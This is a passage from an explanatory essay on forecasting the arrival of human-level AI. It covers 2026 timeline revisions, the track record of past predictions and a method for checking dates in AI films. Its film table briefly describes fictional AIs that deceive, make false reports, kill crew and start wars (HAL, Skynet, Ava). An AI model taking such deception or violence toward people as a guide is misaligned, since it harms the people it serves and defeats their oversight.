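The April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Mowshowitz quotes Lifland on his earlier median. In August the authors stated explicitly that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecasts also exclude any substantial deliberate slowdown.

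### Why the dates moved in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main cause of the many revised forecasts that autumn. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and stressed that this number was also very uncertain.

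*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, takes this to mean that AI by itself had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%.

Several simple extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. In the full model, the simulations that matched the 1.7 had a median date of February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because the simulations that fit both numbers speed up more slowly.

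The filtering deserves some suspicion. If a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, the world may have followed one of the model's rare fast paths, or the model may be wrong. If it is wrong, those paths are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues look for a fault in the model but reach no firm conclusion. They also say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main result.

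### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. The tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and they need no knowledge of colleagues or old code. In METR's own studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

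Ramez Naam calculates from AI companies' data that AI succeeds at 80% of real research tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

The usual reply is that a constant gap only delays the date. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which adds about 20 months if each takes four months. METR's findings partly support this, since it found similar exponential trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use, starting from different levels. Naam disputes that the gap is constant, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

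OpenAI's own figures give some support to both sides. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through each pair of numbers puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling every 19 months. If these trends continue, the horizon will reach 2,000 hours in late 2030 at 50% reliability and about 2047 at 80%.

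These are crude fits to seven months of data from one company, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the tasks. The kinds of task in the sample may also have changed. Still, the fits suggest that AI has been learning to do some long tasks faster than it has become dependable on short ones. Similarly, on METR's benchmark, the 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Over longer periods, METR finds that the two have grown at very similar rates. If those rates diverge, it will matter a great deal whether a forecaster requires 50% or 80% success.

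### Whether computing power can keep growing

Spending on chips has risen rapidly alongside these trends, and it can't keep rising so fast indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on an online forum, attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the ones it gets right. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but once it becomes a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget. The author therefore expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but still gave a median of three years to AGI.

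METR's Anthropic report is evidence against an early slowdown. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration it found. It also saw no major obstacle in computing, data or algorithms for the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times. Later years are less certain. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that by 2030 progress could plausibly have slowed for lack of data or energy, continued at its present rate, or accelerated dramatically.

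A slowdown in computing growth would also affect the models differently. A straight extrapolation of time horizons doesn't account for computing, so its dates would be too early. The AI Futures model does account for it, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in training computation to slow. Their early dates therefore depend on AI research making up for the slowdown.

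### How strong the feedback is

If AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up the research again. This feedback could lead to explosive progress or only a modest boost, depending on what else limits research. Experiments use computing power, and new ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Progress depends on computing power as well as research labour, so multiplying labour alone speeds it up by a smaller factor. Suppose progress grows with the square root of each. To make progress 1.7 times as fast with the same chips, AI would have to multiply labour by 1.7², or almost 3. This is why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress much more important than making staff 1.7 times as productive. It is also a reason to doubt the estimate, which can be right only if AI already provides very large help.

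According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, contrary to METR's view. METR warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that its index covers only tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

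Evidence about research judgement is just as mixed. METR's staff rejected every test that AI designed. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 35% of the work of launching them. But Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research, on tasks with checkable answers. These findings can all be true if AI is good at choosing between ideas when someone can later verify the choice, but bad at coming up with useful ones.

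The case for strong feedback can at least be tested soon. If AI is driving the acceleration and nothing holds it back, Anthropic's pace should keep rising through 2027. If the pace instead stays at about twice the old rate, that would suggest a one-time increase, perhaps from better models or more money, and would be evidence against the earliest forecast dates.

### From coding to human-level AI

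Software suits AI unusually well, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and companies have huge amounts of code to train on. People could still be doing most of the work in law, nursing and plumbing when an automated coder arrives, so it is a mistake to quote that date as the date of human-level AI.

The AI Futures Project avoids that mistake by forecasting the later milestones separately. It argues that AI able to do research will soon find ways to master everything else, though its forecasters disagree about how soon. In August Halstead changed the model's results in both directions. He capped the wait between an automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years in some simulations and left it unlimited in others. He also imposed a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for steps in real research that the model leaves out.

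Top-expert-dominating AI is the only one of the three milestones broad enough to compare with survey definitions of human-level AI. It requires better performance than LEAP's AGI. But it covers only cognitive tasks, so a forecaster who wants a date for HLMI or FAOL has to add the time needed to develop and build robots for the physical tasks.

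## Checking the record of earlier forecasts

Researchers have put dates on human-level AI since the late 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. The early forecasts were far too optimistic. Forecasts of smaller milestones, such as a score on a particular test, can be checked within a few years, and recent ones have mostly been too pessimistic.

### Dates that have passed

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known failed prediction. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the sentence to 1965, when Simon published *The shape of automation for men and management*. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980 instead of 1985. He also collected the other claims in this table.

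| Who | Where | Wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | Talk of 1957, printed in *Operations Research* in 1958 | Within ten years a computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 |
| I. J. Good, mathematician | Report of 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" will take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972 to 1989 |
| Good | Essay of 1962, on machines that take over science | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 |
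| Marvin Minsky, AI researcher | Book of 1967 | "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | 1990s |
| Good | Paper of 1970 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual activities, "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1984 to 2004 |

Simon delivered the 1957 talk himself. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes its central claim, that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". A computer beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Good was unusual in giving ranges, and he moved his date later over time, but both ranges have now passed.

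Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs where their comparative advantage was greatest, such as work on rough ground and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. The context therefore makes Simon's prediction about employment less extreme, but his claim about what machines could do by 1980 is still wrong.

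Minsky may never have made a famous prediction that he is blamed for. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. He denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". The journalist, Brad Darrach, also misspelled the name of the robot in his article and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Famous quotations also give a poor idea of what most researchers thought. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The first two groups, more than half the sample, were too early unless such a machine existed by 2022. The remaining 42% could still be right. According to Muehlhauser, the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. He says the boom of the early 1980s was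 mainly about commercial programs for narrow purposes, and that few experts then discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

### The MIRI dataset

A fairer test would include more predictions, including ones that are rarely quoted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

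AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65 entries. AI Impacts removed duplicates, summary results from surveys, predictions that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed.

People rarely state a median year in public, so AI Impacts recorded up to two years for each prediction. The "probably here" year is the earliest year in which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist, and the "probably not yet" year is the latest year in which it implies that human-level AI probably doesn't exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only a "probably not yet" year, 2080. Across the dataset, the median is 2037 for "probably here" years and 2033 for "probably not yet" years.

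These years depend partly on what people were discussing. Someone who expects AI by 2020 but is talking about 2060 may say only that it will exist in 2060. The "probably here" year is then 40 years later than the speaker expects, so the median of 2037 is best treated as an upper limit on what these people believed.

The groups differ considerably:

| Group | Median "probably here" year, predictions before 2000 | Median "probably here" year, predictions from 2000 on |
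|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | No predictions | 2033 (13 people) |
| Other AI researchers | 1988 (7) | 2051 (16) |
| Futurists | 2031 (8) | 2030 (6) |
| Others | 2036 (3) | 2101 (6) |

Many early AI researchers made their predictions decades before the early futurists did, which may partly explain why they look reckless by comparison. The six predictions from before 1980 still seem unusually optimistic. The median prediction in the dataset puts human-level AI 30 years away, and all six put it sooner. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so with probability (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

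In forecasts made after 2000, the median date from AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so this gap doesn't show that AGI researchers know something their colleagues don't. The forecasts in the MIRI dataset also come from a small community. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of one collection of individual forecasts came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The MIRI dataset includes the Kruel interviews too.

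### The experts who were not experts

The original 95 predictions became well known through Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, *How We’re Predicting AI*. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range, and compared 62 predictions they described as expert with 33 they described as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. The charts for the two groups looked almost identical, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise didn't help in predicting when AI would arrive.

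In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. It had eight columns recording how people arrived at their predictions, for example through a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of these, "expert authority", applied to exactly 62 entries, and someone had apparently read it as a list of experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was based on an error.

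"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts told them. Experts who built a model or gave an argument went into the other group. Nick Bostrom was therefore an "expert", while the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were not. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others were in both groups, because the dataset contained more than one prediction by each. Brad Darrach, the journalist who reported the disputed Minsky quotation, counted as an expert.

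Grace found only about ten obviously doubtful classifications, so the mistaken column does overlap with real expertise. But the overlap is too loose to support the claim that experts and non-experts make the same predictions. When Armstrong repeated the analysis with AI Impacts' four groups, he got different results for each:

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
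|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, and the 13% is probably one person out of eight. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that all kinds of people make the same predictions.

Most of the 2012 paper's other conclusions hold. The predictions still differ by decades, so many must be wrong, whoever made them. The paper also argues that people learn to judge well when they get quick feedback, and that researchers who predict when human-level AI will arrive get almost none. That argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) again called expert judgement of AI timelines poor. That view of the experts' accuracy is defensible, but nobody has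 shown that non-experts do equally well.

The predictions also still favour dates about 20 years away, though less strongly. In the two mislabelled groups combined, 34 of 95 predictions (36%) were for dates 16 to 25 years away, compared with the 20% expected if predictions were spread evenly over the next fifty years. In Armstrong's new analysis, every group except "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years away.

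A cluster like this could come from a habit of choosing dates that are comfortably far away, or from honest forecasts that happen to agree. One test is whether later predictions give shorter waits, as they should if people had a particular year in mind. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the correlation between the date of a prediction and the predicted wait is 0.13, so the waits didn't get shorter. But this is a weak test, because most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds weak evidence for the cluster and little evidence that a bias causes it.

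### Two suspected biases

According to the Maes-Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, people tend to predict that a technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

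AI Impacts looked at age instead. Suppose everyone expects to live to 80 and predicts that AI will arrive the year they turn 80. A 30-year-old would then predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, giving a perfect negative correlation between age and wait. The actual correlation is −0.017, practically zero, which is strong evidence against the law as stated. It doesn't rule out a simpler kind of wishful thinking, because someone of almost any age can hope to live another 20 years.

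The other suspected bias has more support. People choose whether to make public predictions, and those with a surprising date have more reason to do so than those who expect nothing for a century. AI Impacts compared the public statements with seven surveys of roughly similar people and could calculate a difference for four. In three of these, the survey median was 11, 7 and 23 years later than the public statements, and in the fourth it was 2 years earlier. In the other three surveys, the median fell within the range of the public statements.

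AI Impacts describes the gap as "on the order of a decade". The four differences average almost ten years, but the average falls to under six if the other three surveys are counted as showing no difference. The true gap could also be larger than the data suggest, because a public statement may give a later year than the speaker's true median. A reader could reasonably suspect that a date given in an interview is several years earlier than a survey of similar people would give, but seven rough comparisons can't support an exact correction.

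AI Impacts expected a larger effect, about two decades, from asking people who chose their field because they were optimistic about it. That would affect surveys as well as interviews.

### Forecasts of tasks and test scores

Many of the milestones in ESPAI, such as writing a school essay or winning at poker, have now been reached. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander graded the survey's 32 milestones. The 2016 respondents did well. Six milestones arrived earlier than their median forecast and six later, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it first did so that year.

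The 2022 respondents did much worse. By the time Alexander graded them in 2023, nine milestones had arrived before the median date and none after it. All 32 median dates were in 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet have been late, which makes that score less damning. The size of the errors is better evidence, since respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Well-calibrated forecasters should see that happen to only about three of 32 milestones.

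Some of those milestones had been reached before the survey went out, which may have confused respondents. For example, a program beat top poker professionals in 2019, but respondents in 2022 expected this in 2027. But ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey, and the median forecasts for these were between four and ten years. These five errors weren't independent, though, because one system reached all five milestones at once.

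Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for an easy or a hard problem, whatever year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone forecast moved three years later. It would have moved six years if forecasters always gave the same number of years, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind. If he is right, the 2016 respondents looked accurate partly because progress happened to match the numbers they usually give.

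Forecasters have since made a larger error about mathematics. In the December 2024 round, respondents' median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd points out that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although full validation could take years. He had given a related forecast only a 7% chance of coming true by December 2027.

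### What the 2022 tournament found

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks to humanity and discuss their disagreements. Although the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, they differed on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened:

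| AI outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

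The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results probably reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated surprises would be.

The participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be, and the experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps forecasters tend to underestimate progress in software and overestimate it in industrial plant. If so, they could err in different directions for AI that only needs a computer and AI that needs robots, but two climate questions are weak evidence for this.

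Most individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

### Recent forecasts by people who follow AI closely

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most read its newsletter or followed it on social media, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. The table adds forecasts that Todd reviewed in October 2026, including some he made as a member of LEAP.

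| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
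| AI Digest survey | Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI 2027 | Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

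The AI Digest respondents were close on several test scores, though they were forecasting over a much shorter period than most people in the 2022 tournament. They greatly underestimated revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected far more public concern than there was.

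Todd attributes his errors partly to hedging between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one afterwards, but progress continued at the faster rate. He also misread test scores. Going from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a test with low scores can become easy sooner than it seems.

In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. He thinks company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Things they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. He chose which forecasts to discuss and judged his own among them, so the ranking is informative but not independent.

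In January 2026, Dario Amodei said that AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer. Applying Todd's rule, which multiplies the forecast period by one to three, gives a date between July 2026 and January 2029. Todd's comparison doesn't show that the same factor would work for a forecast about AGI several years ahead.

"AI 2027" makes many dated claims, which its authors have graded. In February 2026 they estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, and they moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer. Todd says a later update put the pace at 70–90%. At a constant two-thirds of the pace, an event that the April 2025 scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen in spring 2029. At 90%, it would happen in spring 2028.

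The scenario was too fast overall, although revenue grew faster than it predicted. It described what its writers considered the most likely single path, but their median dates were later, so they partly expected progress to fall behind it. The grading also can't test the most important claim, that AI will greatly speed up AI research, because most of that speed-up comes in the part of the scenario set in 2027.

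### Why milestones may not predict human-level AI

Even if most forecasters have predicted milestones too late, their dates for human-level AI may not be too late by a similar amount, because a forecaster can be right about when a milestone will be reached but wrong about how close it is to human-level AI. For example, Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field in which AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. Someone in 1960 who shared that belief and correctly predicted a computer champion in 1997 would have expected general intelligence to arrive at about the same time.

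The AI Digest survey contains a more direct test. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about HLMI if only one of them thinks the tests measure most of what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who disagree in roughly this way. Scoring their benchmark forecasts would not show which of them is right about HLMI.

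Similarly, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. Some of the tournament's longer forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

If AI reached milestones sooner than a forecaster predicted in past forecasts, that is some reason to distrust their late date for human-level AI, especially if the date depends on AI being unable to do something it can already do. Those errors are much weaker evidence about the remaining obstacles, such as robotics or unsupervised work lasting months, if progress on those has little to do with test scores.

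### Science-fiction writers as forecasters

Long-range forecasts about technology in general have had more time to succeed or fail. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reported on a study he had requested from the consultancy Arb Research. It covered predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they had thought a great deal about the future but were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

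Arb collected 475 files of their books, essays and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction. It excluded their fiction entirely. Researchers searched the files for predictions, and contractors helped to score them as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something that no existing trend suggested. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. Karnofsky then counted those that looked at least 30 years ahead:

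| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Counting the ambiguous cases as misses lowers the rates to 35%, 40% and 28%. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, and that people would read documents on their phone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. That same year, Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983.

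Karnofsky considers the overall record respectable for people making casual guesses. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises an opposing analysis by the programmer Dan Luu, who thinks futurists' record is quite bad. Hit rates don't show who is right, because a writer can raise his rate by predicting the obvious. Some of Heinlein's successes, for example, were predictions that things like time travel would not happen. The difficulty ratings are meant to correct for this, but the raters knew how history had turned out. It may also be odd that Asimov and Clarke did better on the difficult predictions than on the rest.

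Other futurists have had similar results. Karnofsky cites an assessment that judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were right about as often as wrong, but those for 2019 were wrong nearly three times as often as right.

Clarke also co-wrote *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Asimov wrote the robot stories from which *I, Robot* takes its title. But Arb left out their fiction and scored only their predictions about the real world. Clarke's 47% is therefore not the chance that a machine like HAL would exist by 2001, and a film's date needs a separate check.

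## Turning a film into a claim that can be checked

A film's date can be hard to find. Lists of films set in 2025 usually include *Her*, but *Her Predicted 2025*, a post on the film website Peliplat, reports that its writer rewatched parts of the film to look for the year and found no date on screen. The post still praises the director, Spike Jonze, for getting the timing right.

### Five things to find out

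1. Find the year in which the story takes place, and note who supplied it. A caption or a line of dialogue is the best source, followed by the script or the book behind the film. A list that someone compiled years later is the worst, because the film's makers may have had nothing to do with it.
2. Find the year in which the machine first exists. Characters may mention when someone switched it on or how long it has been in use. If it is one of several identical machines, its own date is only the latest possible date for the first of them.
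3. List what the machine does on screen, and leave out what characters merely claim about it. HAL tells a television interviewer that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake, and later wrongly reports a fault in the ship's antenna.
4. Separate the machine from the film's other inventions, such as Moon bases and flying cars. A film's AI rarely depends on these, so the lack of a Moon base in 2001 doesn't count against HAL.
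5. Look for what the makers have said about the date. An interview may show that they meant it as a forecast, or that they never thought of it as one.

For *2001*, the claim could be "By January 1992, someone will have built a computer that can hold a conversation, read lips, beat an astronaut at chess and run a spacecraft." Anyone could have checked that in 1992. "*2001* predicted AI" is too vague to check because it gives neither a year nor an ability.

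Sometimes the claim should also mention price or availability. In *Her*, Theodore buys Samantha, so a laboratory prototype would not be enough to meet the claim. In *Ex Machina*, the inventor Nathan keeps his robot Ava secret in a remote house, so a prototype would be enough.

The table applies the procedure to eight films. "Release" means the first public showing.

| Film | Release | Story date | Machine date | Years from release to machine date | What the machine does | How firm the date is |
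|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Metropolis* | January 1927 | None given; usually 2026 | Same as the story | 99, if 2026 is right | Passes for a particular woman, dances, gives speeches, starts a riot | Weak. The year comes from later editions |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | April 1968 | 2001 | 1992 (1997 in the novel) | 24 (29 for the novel) | Converses, reads lips, recognises faces, plays chess, comments on drawings, runs a ship, kills most of the crew | Firm. HAL states it aloud |
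| *Blade Runner* | June 1982 | November 2019 | 2016 at the latest | 34 | Passes for human without a special test, fights, plans, wins at chess | Firm. Both years appear on screen |
| *The Terminator* | October 1984 | 1984, with scenes in 2029 | Skynet: a few years after 1984. Terminator: by 2029 | A few; 45 | Skynet runs a defence network and starts a war. The Terminator drives, shoots, imitates voices and repairs itself | Captions give 1984 and 2029. Skynet's date is vague |
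| *Terminator 2* | July 1991 | About 1995, with scenes in 2029 | Skynet: August 1997 | 6 | As above; the Terminator also learns from a child | Firm for Skynet, from dialogue. The story date rests on a character's age |
| *I, Robot* | July 2004 | 2035 | 2035 for Sonny; older models have no date | 31 | Robots do housework and errands. Sonny also dreams, argues and keeps secrets | Firm. The year appears on screen |
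| *Her* | October 2013 | None given; usually 2025 | Same as the story | 12, if 2025 is right | Converses, sorts mail, gets a book published, composes music, talks to thousands of people at once | Weak. The year comes from later lists |
| *Ex Machina* | December 2014 | None given; the near future | Same as the story | Perhaps none | Converses, reads faces, draws, walks, deceives two men | The film has no date |

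The four films that give a firm date for their machines set it 6, 24, 31 and 34 years after release. These are famous films chosen by hand, so the numbers don't describe science fiction in general.

### Which of these dates would stand up

Testing "the *Metropolis* forecast for 2026" means testing a paperback publisher's date, since nobody who made the film seems to have chosen that year. Thea von Harbou, who wrote the novel and co-wrote the script, said in the novel's preface that the story belongs to no particular time. A 1963 American paperback moved it to 2026, and Giorgio Moroder's 1984 re-scored version of the film added a title card with the same year. Two film historians preferred a date around 2000.

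The date of *Her* has a similar problem, since critics who saw the film when it came out disagreed about the year. Below the Line, a trade publication for film crews, placed the story ten years ahead. Los Angeles Times' *Spike Jonze’s ‘Her’ a refreshingly original take on a future L.A* placed it two or three decades ahead and noted that the film never specifies the year. On those estimates Samantha could date from anywhere between 2023 and 2043. (The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose 2029.)

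The later estimate came from the newspaper's architecture critic, Christopher Hawthorne, who wrote mostly about the city. The film's Los Angeles has clusters of tall towers and a rail network to rival London's, which would take decades to build. But the towers have nothing to do with the operating system. K.K. Barrett, the film's production designer, made the same distinction in an interview for *De-teching the future* (McCarty Carino, Hughes and Alvarado, 2023). He said everything in the film had been possible at the time except a holographic game and the fast-growing operating system. So the city is little help in working out Samantha's year, and the usual 2025 is no better supported than 2030.

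The year HAL became operational differs between versions of the story. It is 1991 in earlier screenplays, 1992 in the film and 1997 in the novel, even though Clarke and Kubrick developed the film and the novel together. Unlike a forecaster, a storyteller doesn't need a reason to move a date by six years. Since the claim comes from the film, the year to test is 1992. That is the latest year in which the film's first such computer could have started working, because Mission Control has an identical one that may be older. Many people instead test HAL against 2001, the year in the title, which gives engineers nine extra years.

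*Blade Runner* gives dates for its replicants but leaves it unclear whether they are machines. A file on a police screen dates Roy Batty, the leader of the escaped replicants, to January 2016, and the opening text says that his maker began the line early in the century. The same text calls replicants the result of "robot evolution", but the film also shows a man who grows eyes for them in a laboratory. If replicants are artificial people with living brains, a forecast about computers doesn't cover them. The abilities in the table can still be tested, as long as the claim doesn't specify what the machine is made of.

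In the *Terminator* films, the arrival of AI depends on time travel. According to the second film, Skynet, the military computer network that turns on humanity, becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997. It exists because an engineer studied a chip from a robot that Skynet itself had sent back from 2029. Without time travel, nothing in the film explains why an intelligent machine would exist in 1997 or indicates how long ordinary research would have taken. The date passes the first two steps of the procedure but fails the fourth, so it is a poor example of a film forecast, though it is probably the best-known date in the table.

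### Why film-makers choose the dates they do

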